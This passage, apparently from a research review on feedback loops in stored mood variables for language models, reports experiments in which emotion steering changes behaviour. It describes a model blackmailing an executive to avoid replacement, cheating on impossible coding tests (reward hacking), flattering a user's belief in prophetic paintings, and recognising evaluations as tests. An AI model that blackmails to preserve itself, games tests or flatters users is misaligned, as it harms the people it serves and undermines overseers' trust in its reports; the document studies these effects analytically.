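In Llama, positions along the two directions correlated with the model's own ratings at 0.97 for valence and 0.87 for arousal. In a harder test against human ratings of 44,728 words, the correlation was 0.71 for valence but only 0.23 for arousal. The researchers attribute the low arousal figure to the lack of context, because a single word gives little indication of how intense a situation is.

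Llama refused more when steered towards low arousal and less when steered towards high arousal. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the unsteered model refused 86.5% of the time. Moderate steering of 0.10 raised this to 90.0% with low arousal and lowered it to 82.5% with high arousal. At the strongest setting, 0.45, high arousal cut HarmBench refusals to 5%. At the same setting, low arousal raised refusals from 8% to 86% on XSTest, which checks for needless refusals. But between 29% and 71% of replies at that strength were abnormal, so these extreme figures are less reliable. The Qwen models needed steering about seven times as strong for comparable effects.

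Valence matters more for a system that stores a single mood number, but its effect was less consistent. Steering Llama towards low valence at 0.30 raised refusals on XSTest from 8% to 55%, and steering towards high valence lowered them to 2%. The pattern was less clear on the other refusal tests.

Sun, Yan and colleagues also measured sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users or please them at the expense of accuracy. On political questions where the user had stated a view, Llama agreed with the user 78% of the time. At a strength of 0.30, low arousal reduced this to 61% and high arousal raised it to 84%. Low valence reduced it to 47%. But on questions about language research, both low and high valence reduced agreement. A low mood might therefore make this model refuse more and agree less, although valence alone wouldn't predict this reliably.

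The researchers propose that steering works largely by changing how likely particular words are. Llama began 77% of its refusals with "I can't" and none of its other replies. A model scores each next token by comparing the final residual stream with an output vector for that token. The output vectors for typical refusal tokens pointed slightly towards low valence and low arousal, while those for compliant tokens such as "Here" pointed slightly towards high valence. Adding a low-valence vector therefore raises the scores of refusal tokens.

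To test whether these words mattered, the researchers recorded the scores of 21 typical tokens at the start of a reply and held them fixed while the model wrote the rest. Refusals on HarmBench fell from 86.5% to 26.0%. Fixing the scores of 21 random tokens changed nothing.

This doesn't show that the decoder would read a refusal as a low mood. Output vectors affect which word the model writes, whereas a decoder reads the states the model computes after the word is in the text. Sofroniew and colleagues provide some evidence that a decoder would read refusals this way. They searched transcripts from Claude's training for passages that strongly activated each emotion vector, and found that the "angry" vector activated on refusals of harmful requests. Anger has low valence and high arousal, so this agrees with the Llama result on valence but conflicts with it on arousal. Because the researchers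 chose passages with strong activation, the examples don't show how a decoder would read a typical refusal.

If both halves hold, refusals could sustain themselves for a while, since Simhi and colleagues found that one refusal often follows another. But the process needs a user who keeps making requests the model might refuse, so someone asking about train times would rarely start it.

The same apology could lower the mood in one system and raise it in another. The model that rated frustration for Soligo and colleagues gave a plain apology for repeated failure a score of 1 or 2, which counts as slightly negative. In Claude, the "loving" vector rises at the start of a reply to a complaint.

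### Whether unpleasant moods have a higher gain

Steering results give a rough check for unequal gains, because a mood that affects replies more strongly could also have a stronger echo. Sun, Yan and colleagues steered Llama in both directions while it answered neutral questions and continued neutral stories. At maximum strength, the two effects were almost equal. Pleasant steering raised the text's rated valence by 0.75 on a 1-to-5 scale, and unpleasant steering lowered it by 0.73.

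Maximum unpleasant steering also badly damaged the text, so the ratings in this comparison may partly reflect that damage. In the refusal tests, 84% to 94% of replies were abnormal at that setting. The experiment also didn't return the ratings to the model as a stored mood.

Sofroniew and colleagues found a larger effect on the unpleasant side when Claude chose between activities. They steered on the words describing some of the activities, which changed those activities' scores in a ranking based on chess ratings. The "blissful" vector raised the scores by an average of 212 points, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. Hostility isn't the exact opposite of bliss, though, so this doesn't establish that unpleasant moods generally have stronger effects.

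### How desperation affects behaviour

Even if a downward drift is unlikely, its effects could be serious. Sofroniew and colleagues tested how emotion vectors affected blackmail in a scenario where the model played an email assistant at a fictional company. The model learns from the emails that another AI system will soon replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The researchers used an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the final version recognized the scenario as a test so often that it did not blackmail anyone.

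They also gave the model programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. In one, it had to add up a list of numbers faster than Python's built-in function. The numbers in each test list were evenly spaced, so the model could cheat by checking a few entries and applying a formula, which would give wrong answers for other lists. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means passing the test without doing the intended task.

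| Steering, at 5% of the residual stream's typical length | Blackmail | Cheating on the list task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |

Across seven programming tasks, the cheating rate rose from about 5% with strong steering away from "desperate" to about 70% with strong steering towards it. For "calm", the rate fell from about 65% to about 10% over the same range.

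Steering towards "happy" and towards "sad" both reduced blackmail, so the results don't support a simple rule that a more negative mood leads to worse behaviour. A little anger increased blackmail, but extreme anger made the model give up its leverage by revealing the affair to the whole company. A mood variable that stored only valence would record sadness and desperation as similar, although they had opposite effects on blackmail.

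In the list task, steering towards "desperate" increased cheating without leaving obvious signs of emotion in the text. A decoder that processed the finished text without the injected vector might therefore miss a mood that had changed the model's behaviour. Decoding this way would keep the loop gain down, but it could also hide the effect from the designer.

The desperation reading could also fall because the model cheated. In an unsteered example of cheating, the "desperate" vector became more active as tests failed and less active after the cheating solution passed. If a system wrote that reading back into the model, desperation could encourage a shortcut, and the shortcut could bring the mood back towards normal, so the mood would look stable in the logs while the code got worse.

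### Emotional effects over an agent's chain of decisions

*How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) claims that emotional biases accumulate along the chain of decisions made by an agent, a system that uses a language model to carry out a task in several steps. If so, agents might be especially vulnerable to drift. The paper's method, E-STEER, uses a sparse autoencoder to find features for valence, arousal and dominance (a sense of control) in Qwen3-8B. It then adds a corresponding vector after layer 17, with each emotional dimension set between −10 and 10.

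The agent had a planner, an executor that carried out the plan, and a decider that could ask for a new plan and chose the final answer. Its tasks came from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several texts; GAIA, a set of problems for general assistants; and a collection of science questions. The researchers compared results at several fixed emotional settings.

Mildly negative valence often helped. At −3, the share of workable plans was 33.2% higher than in the neutral setting, and the overall success rate was 16.0% higher. In separate safety tests without the agent, the same setting reduced the rate of unsafe output by 52.7%. Positive valence helped at other stages. At +6, the decider triggered new plans 23.2% less often than at neutral, and at +3 it was best at choosing the executor's highest-confidence answer.

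Valence made a larger difference in the agent tests. The gap between the best and worst overall success rates was 145.2% of the average, compared with 71.2% for single-model reasoning tasks. Effects adding up over several steps could explain this, but so could the agent's different tasks and additional components.

The experiment doesn't show a mood growing from step to step, because the mood setting stayed fixed instead of being updated from readings. Errors can accumulate even when the mood doesn't change. If a mood lowered the chance of success at each step from 95% to 90%, the chance of completing ten steps would fall from 60% to 35%. Sun, Li and colleagues leave the study of emotional states that change during a task to future work.

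### The case for upward drift

A loop could also run away towards warmth and agreement. In Claude, steering towards "happy", "loving" or "calm" increased sycophancy, while steering away from them reduced it and made replies harsher. In an example from Sofroniew and colleagues, a user believes that their paintings predict the future. Without steering, the model politely explained coincidence and suggested a dated, witnessed test. With strong steering towards "loving", it called the supposed ability a profound gift.

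This could start a loop through the user. A flattering reply might please the user, who would then write more warmly and raise the next reading. A harsh reply might have the opposite effect and drive the mood down. The steering tests measured only single responses, so they didn't test either possibility.

A designer who guards only against low moods would miss some less obvious problems that a happy mood can cause. Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2026) tested emotions and personality traits in four models, and report in *Psychological Steering in LLMs* that joy could make a model less robust to misleading claims, less aware of privacy and more biased in its preferences. Anger made replies more toxic but also made models better at resisting attempts to extract private information.

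The best-known example of upward drift comes from conversations between two copies of the same model. According to Ko and Geiping's summary of Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), more than 90% of these conversations moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to brief, symbolic messages, a pattern Anthropic called a "spiritual bliss" attractor. According to *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025), the models had only a minimal, open-ended instruction to interact.

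*Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in other models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sorted each conversation into one of six phases, the last two of which counted as bliss. Conversations between copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B reached the bliss phases in the first half and stayed there. Some other conversations in the study never reached them.

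Ko and Geiping relay one possible explanation, that each copy returns a slightly stronger version of the other's positive tone. In the loop equation, this would be a gain above 1 that works entirely through the text. If each message were 10% warmer than the last, warmth would grow almost sevenfold in 20 messages. This is still a hypothesis, and the phase labels describe a conversation's subject and style, not a valence reading. Short symbolic messages might also reflect repetition more than happiness.

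Conversations like these can also settle into states other than bliss. In Ko and Geiping's own experiment, copies of the same model debated 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. A program converted the text into vectors representing its meaning, and each model's conversations ended in their own region of the vector space. The pattern was broadly the same when the copies weren't assigned sides. The experiment didn't measure mood, but its results suggest that the direction of drift depends on the model and the situation.

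The evidence for upward drift is about as strong as the evidence for downward drift, and both come from unusual conditions. Gemma's distress followed repeated rejection, while the bliss conversations had no human user and no task. Anthropic's original example of upward drift arose without outside pressure, so it is hard to argue that models left alone generally become more negative.

### Whether the loop has a negative bias

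No experiment has shown a negative bias in a complete mood loop, and the evidence doesn't support expecting one in general. A negative bias is plausible in some systems, such as one built on Gemma whose users keep rejecting its answers, or one whose decoder's zero point was set using a model before post-training. It might also occur in an assistant that often has to refuse requests, if its decoder scores refusals as unpleasant.

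A researcher could check a particular system by extending the pulse test to three copies of the same neutral conversation, with starting moods of −0.5, 0 and 0.5. In the basic loop equation, the average of the outer two moods equals the middle one. If the middle mood falls below zero, the readings are biased negative, and the system would need a better zero point or a different decoder. If the average of the outer two falls below the middle one, unpleasant moods have a higher gain than pleasant ones, and even a perfectly calibrated decoder could leave the system in a low mood.

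## Mood lock-in: why a state can outlast its cause

A stored mood can outlast its cause because the update rule is slow, because the loop has two stable moods, or because the earlier conversation keeps producing the same readings. These cases look the same in a short log, where the user apologizes and the mood stays low. If the update rule is slow, the mood recovers once the conversation has continued long enough. If the loop has two stable moods, the mood stays low until something pushes it out of that state. If the earlier conversation is the cause, the mood stays low for as long as the old text keeps influencing the readings.

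### How psychologists measure inertia

Psychologists study persistent moods in people under the name emotional or affective inertia. They ask people to rate their feelings several times a day and estimate how well each rating x predicts the next:

x(next) = c + φx + error

The coefficient φ is the autocorrelation and corresponds to the per-turn factor f in the mood loop. If φ is 0, the present feeling carries no information about the next one. If φ is close to 1, feelings hardly change between ratings.

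*Blinded by and Stuck in Negative Emotions*, by Moeck, Mortlock and colleagues (2022), gives the example of someone walking home alone at night. Fear is useful during the walk but should subside once the person is safely home. According to *Emotional Inertia is Associated with Lower Well-Being*, high inertia may mean that emotions have become detached from events and from a person's efforts to regulate them. But some inertia is probably useful, and a mood system without any would have no lasting mood.

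A high φ in a mood log is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show what caused the inertia. Someone having a bad week will give a run of low ratings even if each feeling fades quickly, and a person with two stable moods would also have a high φ. Inertia is also a poor predictor. *Early warning signals in psychopathology* found that autocorrelation was related to how severe people's symptoms already were, but for almost all the feelings studied it didn't predict later increases in symptoms.

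Lücke, Scott and colleagues (2025) asked in *What happens at night?* whether an emotional process continues overnight, pauses until morning, stops, or changes in some other way. In 254 people who rated their feelings about every two and a half hours during the day, evening feelings predicted morning feelings better than the length of the gap would suggest. The question of what happens during a gap also applies to mood systems, where a mood variable stored between sessions pauses. If a user quarrels with the assistant on Friday and returns on Monday, the mood is the same as when they left, although nothing in the loop has amplified it.

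### A mood that recovers slowly

Some designers deliberately make a mood slow to change. *Springdrift* (2026), software for running language-model agents over long periods, calculates five values from records of the agent's work and shows them to the agent in a line of text. One of them, calm, has an update rate of 0.15 so that it reflects accumulated pressure rather than momentary spikes. Without feedback, a disturbance to calm has a half-life of a little over four cycles. If the line of text created feedback with a gain of 0.8, the half-life would be about 23 cycles.

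The most direct experiment on slow recovery is *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics*, by the independent researcher Sukesh Subaharan. The system uses a 7-billion-parameter model, estimates mood from the text with VADER, a word-based sentiment tool, and writes the stored mood into the prompt. The experiment therefore covers storage and feedback across turns, but not reading mood from the model's hidden layers or writing it to them.

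Every conversation followed the same 25-turn philosophical script, which became hostile at turn 6 and conciliatory at turn 14. Subaharan ran four versions of the system five times each. Three of them stored a mood and used this rule, in which u is the latest change in mood and μ is the momentum:

u(next) = μu + (1 − μ)(r − m)

m(next) = m + u(next)

A run counted as recovered if valence rose above zero at some point after its minimum. The hysteresis figure is the area between the falling and rising parts of the valence curve.

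| Version | Runs that recovered | Average recovery turn | Hysteresis |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stored mood | 0 of 5 | None | 0 |
| Momentum 0 | 5 of 5 | 14 | 4.36 |
| Momentum 0.8 | 5 of 5 | 14 | 6.85 |
| Momentum 0.95 | 0 of 5 | None | 21.19 |

The two versions with no recoveries failed for opposite reasons. Without a stored mood, valence stayed near zero throughout, so there was little to recover from. With momentum at 0.95, valence fell a long way and was still negative when the script ended.

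In the version with zero momentum, the stored mood was the latest reading, so its hysteresis of 4.36 must come from the shape of the readings rather than from slow updating. Both the script and the feedback through the prompt influenced the readings.

The update rule shows how slow the other two versions were. Suppose every reading is 0. Because u is the difference between the current mood and the previous one, the two equations combine into

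m(next) = 2μm − μm(previous)

Solutions have the form zⁿ, where n is the number of turns and

z² − 2μz + μ = 0

For μ between 0 and 1, this gives z = μ ± i√(μ(1 − μ)). Because z has an imaginary part, the mood oscillates around zero. The magnitude of z is √μ, so the oscillations shrink by that factor each turn, and one full cycle takes 2π/arccos(√μ) turns.

With momentum at 0.8, the swings keep 89% of their size each turn and a full swing takes about 14 turns. With momentum at 0.95, they keep 97.5% and a full swing takes about 28 turns, which is longer than the experiment. The mood may therefore have been slow to change rather than permanently stuck. Subaharan notes that a longer dialogue might show the mood eventually recovering.

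But momentum may not be the whole explanation. In an invented example, each of the eight hostile turns gives a reading of −0.5 and every later turn gives 0. With a momentum of 0.95, the rule lowers the mood to −0.67 at turn 15 and brings it back above zero at turn 23. If the conciliatory turns read +0.5, the mood is back above zero by turn 20. With these readings, a system without feedback would have recovered just before the end.

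Feedback could account for the extra delay. Replacing r with s + gm changes the equation for z to

z² − [2μ + (1 − μ)g]z + μ = 0

The last term is still μ, so unless the gain is very close to 1, the swings shrink by the same factor of √μ per turn, and measuring only that rate would not reveal the feedback. Feedback does make the swings longer. At a gain of 0.5, a full swing takes 40 turns instead of 28, and the mood in the example with neutral later turns doesn't rise above zero until turn 29.

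Even without feedback, readings of about −0.2 after turn 14 would have kept the mood below zero until the end. That would be somewhat surprising, because the version with zero momentum had positive readings by then. The readings Subaharan logged at each turn should show which explanation is right.

The recovery at turn 14 with momentum at 0.8 is also hard to interpret. Subaharan attributes it to the change in the user's tone, and the version with zero momentum supports this. But half an oscillation takes about seven turns at 0.8, so a mood that fell at the start of the hostile phase would be rising again at about turn 14 anyway. Testing a hostile phase of a different length would distinguish the two explanations.

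Under other update rules, the state fades much sooner. *Gubernaut* (2026) describes a controller that stores an arousal level for an agent and raises it when a user attacks. After four hostile turns, the user apologized and asked to work together. Arousal then fell in all four model families, by 19% to 36% per turn in the three with published values. Under an earlier version of the controller, arousal stayed high, which suggests that the controller's rule was at fault, not the models.

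### Two stable moods

In the basic loop equation, the gain is the same at every mood, so a mood either settles at one resting value or runs away. If the gain is high near neutral but falls as the mood becomes more extreme, the loop can have two resting values. A simple example with an update rate of 1 is

m(next) = s + tanh(2m)

Tanh rises steeply through zero and flattens out at −1 and 1. Near a neutral mood, the gain is about 2. Strengthening an already strong mood adds very little to the next reading. A hard limit on the stored mood would have a similar flattening effect.

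Without any conversation signal, a resting mood satisfies m = tanh(2m), which has solutions at 0 and about ±0.96. Zero is unstable. If a mild remark moves the mood to −0.05, it reaches −0.37 after three neutral turns and −0.94 after six. At ±0.96, the gain is below 0.2, so small disturbances fade quickly. Two conversations can therefore receive identical neutral turns and stay at opposite moods forever because of something that happened long before.

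Moderate kindness doesn't free the negative mood. A steady signal of 0.25 raises it from −0.96 to −0.55, where it stays, and it falls back when the signal ends. The negative resting mood disappears only when the signal is strong enough to remove the point where the loop balances. At the threshold, the gain at that point is exactly 1:

2[1 − tanh²(2m)] = 1

This gives tanh(2m) = −0.71 and m = −0.44. Since s = m − tanh(2m), the threshold is about 0.27.

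A signal above the threshold must also last long enough to make the mood positive. With a signal of 0.30, the mood rises slowly and becomes positive only on the 12th turn. If the user stops being kind after ten turns, the mood is still −0.20 and falls back towards −0.96. A lower update rate would slow the whole process without changing the resting moods or the threshold.

The size of the barrier depends on the gain near neutral. The table replaces the 2 in tanh(2m) with other values.

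| Gain near neutral | Stable moods without a signal | Steady signal needed to flip a negative mood |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | None; the mood recovers by itself |
| 1.2 | ±0.66 | 0.05 |
| 2 | ±0.96 | 0.27 |
| 3 | ±0.99 | 0.43 |

A system has hysteresis, in the usual sense, when its state depends on its history as well as its present input. This loop has it, because a mood that turned negative at a signal of −0.27 needs a signal of +0.27 to turn positive again. The area that Subaharan measured is weaker evidence, because a slow mood with only one resting value also lags in both directions, which produces an area without a second stable state.

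Some researchers have proposed that human depression can outlast its cause in this way. *Major depressive disorder and bistability in an HPA-CNS toggle switch* presents a mathematical model of the body's stress-hormone system and the brain, with two stable states, one healthy and one depressed. In the model, a depressed person recovers only if stress falls below its previous normal level and stays there for weeks. The paper suggests that this may explain why about 30% of depressed patients with Cushing's disease, in which a tumour raises the stress hormone cortisol, remain depressed after the tumour is successfully treated.

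When *Major depressive disorder as a nonlinear dynamic system* appeared, the evidence for two stable mood states in people was indirect. Patients reported that depression and their normal state felt like separate conditions, but researchers hadn't tested this systematically. The paper looked for two clusters in the distribution of a person's symptoms over time. A developer could do the same with a log of the model's decoded mood. Two clusters would be consistent with two stable moods, but a user who alternated between good and bad days could also produce them.

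No published experiment has shown two stable moods in a language model. Ko and Geiping found stable end regions, but each model had its own. When they repeated some of the debates with three random seeds, the conversations ended in similar regions each time, which looks more like one resting state per model than two. But every debate on a topic began from the same neutral statement, so a second state had little chance to appear. A proper test would need to start the same model in very different states.

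### Persistence in the dialogue history

A mood can also last because the old text, along with any traces in the cache, continues to affect each reading. This can happen even if the feedback loop is stable.

*Pole-Anchored Measurement of Relational Positioning* (Chen, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that a conversation can preserve a state in this way. The study measured whether an assistant directs a lonely user towards other people or presents itself as the user's only support. A model scored this from 0 to 6, separately from the reply's warmth. The study didn't measure mood.

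Chen used different system prompts to establish a highly dependent relationship in some conversations and one with clear boundaries in others. Chen then replaced these prompts with a generic one and continued both kinds of conversation with identical neutral messages. To measure each conversation without affecting the rest of it, Chen copied it, added a neutral test message to the copy, scored the answer and discarded the copy.

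In conversations of up to 36 turns, the two states stayed about 60 points apart on a 100-point scale. They levelled off after about six turns and didn't become more extreme. The effect appeared in two generations of Qwen and in Yi-1.5-9B.

Two further tests point to the text as the cause. After Chen inserted turns that disturbed the relationship, the state returned to its earlier level if Chen later cut those turns from the history, but hardly recovered if they stayed. Shuffling the turns that had established the relationship made little difference, so the accumulated content seems to matter more than its order.

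The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. By one measure, the dependent state kept 90% to 96% of its original displacement after the prompt changed, and the state with boundaries kept 63% to 77%. In a later comparison, relational positioning kept only 46%, while facts about the user kept 78%. Human judges agreed well on extreme replies but hardly at all on those in the middle of the scale. The 60-point gap avoids that problem because it compares extremes, but the study provides little evidence about mild drift.

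Most of the conversations were also artificial. A conversation that had become dependent without a special system prompt showed the same persistence, but real support dialogues between people never became dependent enough to test. Chen didn't inject a vector or store a mood, so the results apply only to the part of the loop that runs through text.

The results don't establish two stable states. Short conversations appeared to have a single resting state, although according to another part of the paper, the downward half of that test never ran. Chen also withdrew an earlier claim of bistability. The gap in the long conversations could come from their two different histories, each of which keeps supplying its own evidence about how the assistant should behave.

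The amount of history the system keeps should therefore matter. In *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, Kaplanski (2026) had GPT-4o-mini continue its own text for 30 steps and inserted a passage partway through. Some runs kept the full history, while others kept only the latest 12,000 characters. Kaplanski measured whether the passage moved the text out of its original cluster of similar texts and whether the text was still outside it at the end.

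With a 400-token passage, this happened in about 50% of runs with the full history and 36% with the shorter one. Longer passages raised the figure to 75–80% with the full history, but Kaplanski didn't test passages that long with the shorter history. The two can therefore be compared fairly only at 400 tokens, where the shorter history had a moderate benefit. The clusters describe the content and style of the text, not its mood.

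Kaplanski also found two ways that tests of lock-in can mislead. About 35% of paired runs ended in different clusters even without an inserted passage, because the model picks words partly at random. A stricter measure of whether the text stayed in the cluster it first moved to seemed to show less persistence after some of the longest passages, but most of that dip disappeared when the runs continued for another 50 steps. As in Subaharan's experiment, a fixed end point can make a slow change look permanent or a temporary pattern look like a property of the system.

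Moving the old text to a different place in the prompt may not end the mood. In one test with impossible puzzles, Soligo and colleagues put Gemma's whole conversation into a single user message that quoted its earlier replies. By the eighth turn, 77% of responses showed high frustration, about as many as in an ordinary chat. A developer who starts a new session but pastes in the old transcript as background could bring the mood back.

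A single earlier reply has a much weaker effect. Simhi and colleagues repeated their carryover test on Llama 3.1 8B, holding the current question fixed and varying the previous reply, for example whether it was a refusal. On the two sets of refusal questions, their measure T was 1.17 and 1.05, compared with averages across models of 1.57 and 1.59 in the original test. A T of 1 means no carryover. The drop supports the suspicion that similar questions produced much of the original persistence. The comparison isn't exact, because the new test covered only one model and only questions that the model sometimes refused and sometimes answered.

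The number of turns may explain the difference from Chen's results. Simhi and colleagues found that replies two and three turns back still had a small effect, and Chen's relationships developed over several consistent turns. So the effect of one curt answer about trains might fade quickly, while six in a row could set how the assistant behaves for the rest of the conversation.

A model's hidden state can also lag behind a change in its behaviour. Simhi and colleagues measured how far the hidden state moved towards the typical state for the new behaviour when a model switched, for example, from refusing to answering. Across all the behaviours, it moved 77% of the way on average. If moods work similarly, a decoder could still record some of the old mood after the wording has recovered.

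A cheerful conversation could hold a mood in place just as well as a hostile one. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) found that models' final answers usually stayed close to their preceding response, and that this held about equally whether the earlier conversation was of high or low quality.

### Telling the causes apart

A researcher could separate the causes by extending the pulse test to four starting moods, for example −0.9, −0.3, 0.3 and 0.9. Each copy would first spend a few turns at its assigned mood so that its replies expressed that mood. The neutral messages would then continue for at least 50 turns. After that, the researcher would replace the replies from the opening turns with neutral ones, rebuild the cache and let the conversations continue.

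| Cause | After many neutral turns | After replacing the old replies |
|---|---|---|
| Slow update rule | All moods approach the same value | Little further change |
| Two stable moods | Moods gather at two values | The two groups remain |
| Dialogue history | Moods stay spread out according to their histories | Moods approach the same value |

The intermediate starting moods are important because conversations started only at −0.9 and 0.9 would end up far apart whether the cause was two stable moods or two persistent histories.

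A real system could combine these causes, and a partial reset would then fail. Suppose old replies also lower every reading by 0.1 in the tanh(2m) loop. The user would need a steady signal of 0.37 instead of 0.27 to move the mood out of its negative state. If a developer set the stored mood to zero but left the old replies in place, the mood would fall back to −0.95 after four neutral turns.

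## Stabilizers: decay, limits, gating and feedback control

### Decay towards neutral

The simplest remedy is to pull the stored mood towards a neutral baseline on every turn. If the baseline is 0 and decay removes a fraction δ of the mood each turn, the update rule becomes

m(next) = m + λ(r − m) − δm

With r = s + g·m, the per-turn factor is 1 − λ(1 − g) − δ. The loop doesn't run away as long as

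g < 1 + δ/λ

Decay raises the gain at which the loop becomes unstable. Without decay, that limit is 1. With an update rate of 0.3 and a decay of 0.1, it is about 1.33. At a gain of 1.1, the loop without decay multiplies the mood by 1.03 each turn, so the mood keeps growing. With decay, the multiplier is 0.93, and the mood halves in about 9.5 neutral turns.

The table uses the same update rate and decay. The last two columns show where the mood settles if every turn has a signal of −0.1, which could come from a decoder offset or from a mildly unpleasant conversation.

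| Loop gain | Factor without decay | Factor with decay | Resting mood without decay | Resting mood with decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.60 | −0.10 | −0.075 |
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.75 | −0.20 | −0.12 |
| 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.87 | −1.00 | −0.23 |
| 1.1 | 1.03 | 0.93 | None; runs away | −0.43 |
| 1.4 | 1.12 | 1.02 | None; runs away | None; runs away |

Decay also weakens moods that the conversation justifies. The update rule can be rearranged as

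m(next) = m + (λ + δ)[λ/(λ + δ) · r − m]

So decay has the same effect as multiplying every reading by λ/(λ + δ), which is 0.75 here, and raising the update rate to 0.4. This shrinks the old mood's contribution to the reading and the conversation's contribution by the same proportion. Without feedback, if a user is rude on every turn, with a signal of −0.5, the mood settles at −0.375 instead of −0.5. At a gain of 0.5, decay also shortens the mood's half-life from 4.3 turns to 2.4, which removes part of the persistence that the designer added the mood variable to create.

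Weak decay may not prevent lock-in. In the earlier example with two stable moods, the gain near neutral was 2. At an update rate of 0.3, the decay would have to exceed 0.3 to remove those two moods. A decay of 0.1 only moves them from ±0.96 to about ±0.64.

The decay also has to run per turn. *Aura*'s emotional state drifts back to its baseline between sessions, and a designer might make a mood lose 10% of its value per hour. If a user sends 40 messages in that hour, the decay per turn is about 0.0026, which raises the stability limit only from 1 to about 1.009. This rule would clear a mood overnight but hardly slow runaway during a busy conversation.

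There is little direct evidence that decay works as a stabilizer. *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* argues that a simple state update is enough for a mood to recover after a hostile phase. But its rule pulls the mood towards the latest reading rather than a fixed baseline, and strong momentum can delay recovery past the end of the test. Fading an echo within a single reply failed, which Glover attributes to the small model needing a sustained push against its existing preferences. A designer could avoid this by keeping the injection constant throughout each reply and reducing the stored mood only between turns.

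### Limits on the stored mood

Clipping keeps the mood between −M and M by replacing any value outside that range with the nearest limit. This guarantees that growth stops, without changing values inside the range.

However, when the gain is above 1, the clip can hold the mood at the limit. At −M, the loop would next produce

−M − λ(g − 1)M + λs

before clipping. This is above −M only if s is greater than (g − 1)M. With M at 1, the conversation needs a signal above 0.1 to move the mood off the limit at a gain of 1.1, and above 0.5 at a gain of 1.5. If the decoder also reads every turn 0.1 too low, these thresholds rise to 0.2 and 0.6.

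Clipping stops the mood from growing without bound, but it can leave the mood stuck near the limit. At a gain of 1.1, a steady signal of 0.2 from a pleasant user takes 24 turns to bring the mood from −1 to above zero. If the user stops being pleasant after 15 turns, the mood falls back to −1.

A smaller M makes it easier for the mood to leave the limit, since halving M halves the threshold, but the system can no longer distinguish strong moods. With M at 0.5, a bad insult and a serious threat might both produce a mood of −0.5. Clipping also does nothing to counter a decoder offset until the mood reaches the limit.

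Another option is to limit the injected mood instead of the stored one. Suppose the encoder never writes a mood beyond ±0.5. At a gain of 1.1, the echo is then at most 0.55, so the stored mood settles at ±0.55 in a neutral conversation. The threshold for escape is the same as when the stored mood is clipped at ±0.5, but the designer can set this limit by measuring the injection strength at which replies start to deteriorate.

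### Subtracting the injection's expected effect

Since the system knows which mood it wrote, it can estimate how much that mood raised the reading and subtract the estimate. If the designer has measured the effect as ĝ, the corrected reading is

r − ĝm = s + (g − ĝ)m

The remaining loop gain is g − ĝ. In the earlier example with a total gain of 0.9, subtracting only the 0.6 that comes from self-reading lowers the gain to 0.3. The loop then multiplies a constant offset by about 1.4 instead of 10.

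The designer could also subtract the effects of the reply and the cache, but those effects are harder to estimate. A mood of −0.5 might barely change an answer about train times but strongly change advice about a quarrel. Subtracting a single average would remove too much in the first case and too little in the second.

Subtracting too much gain is safer than subtracting too little. If the true gain is 0.2 and the system subtracts 0.6, the remaining gain is −0.4. The loop is still stable, but a steady signal produces a mood about 71% as strong as it should be. If the true gain is 1.5, subtracting 0.6 leaves 0.9, which still multiplies offsets by ten.

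Task-vector experiments by Shih and colleagues give subtraction some support, though not for mood readings. Subtraction takes less compute than a separate uninjected pass, but it can't undo a mood's effect on how the model interprets a message.

### Gating, extinction and reset

A gate lets the system write the mood back only in some contexts. Glover's echo system, for example, activates a stored emotion only when the present scene resembles the one in which it arose. If an argument about refunds produced a bad mood, a gated system could write that mood back when the user returns to refunds, but not when the user asks about trains.

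Closing the gate even occasionally could stabilize a loop. Suppose the gain is 1.1 and the update rate is 0.3. The mood then grows by 3% on each turn when the gate is open. When the gate is closed, nothing is injected, so the mood falls to 70% of its value if the reading is neutral and old text and cache entries have little effect. One closed turn therefore cancels the growth from about 12 open ones.

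The system has to keep updating the mood while the gate is closed. If the gate freezes the stored mood as well as blocking the injection, the mood will be as strong when the topic returns as it was when the gate closed.

Chawla and Dhiman provide some evidence that the injection can change from turn to turn without a long delay. An earlier round of their experiment used irregular schedules of cool and warm turns. The character moved in the planned direction on 34 of 57 switches and in the opposite direction once. With a random neuron, the counts were 18 and 9. The warm turns were also steered, so the test doesn't show what happens when a gate turns the injection off.

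A gate gives the least protection when a conversation stays on one subject. A user who keeps arguing about the same refund keeps the gate open on every turn, so feedback can grow without interruption. Finer gating would be difficult with Glover's method, which was less reliable at telling similar scenes apart. Glover suggests setting the similarity threshold according to the application. A low threshold would miss fewer real threats but cause more false alarms, and in a mood loop each false alarm would also be another chance for feedback.

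The basic loop equation suggests why extinction, the weakening of a fear through safe exposure, might fail. Suppose a system stores a fearful memory of warehouses and, after each safe visit, moves the memory's strength part of the way towards the fear it reads during the visit. Recalling the memory raises that reading, so if each unit of recalled fear adds 1.1 units, every safe visit strengthens the fear.

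A system could avoid this by reading the safe visit in a pass without injection, or by judging the outcome from events, such as whether a software deployment failed. Glover also argues that a system needs recalibration as well as extinction. An agent that has seen one failed deployment should become less afraid of deployments in general without forgetting the specific fault that caused the failure.

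Glover's proposed rules include a right to delete harmful emotional memories and would let either the user or the AI switch the memory off at any time. But deletion wouldn't stabilize an unstable loop. With a gain of 1.1 and an offset of −0.1, a system that resets its mood to zero whenever it falls below −0.5 would need to reset about every 14 turns. Each reset would also erase any mood that the user's behaviour justified, and traces of the old mood in the text and cache could bring it back sooner.

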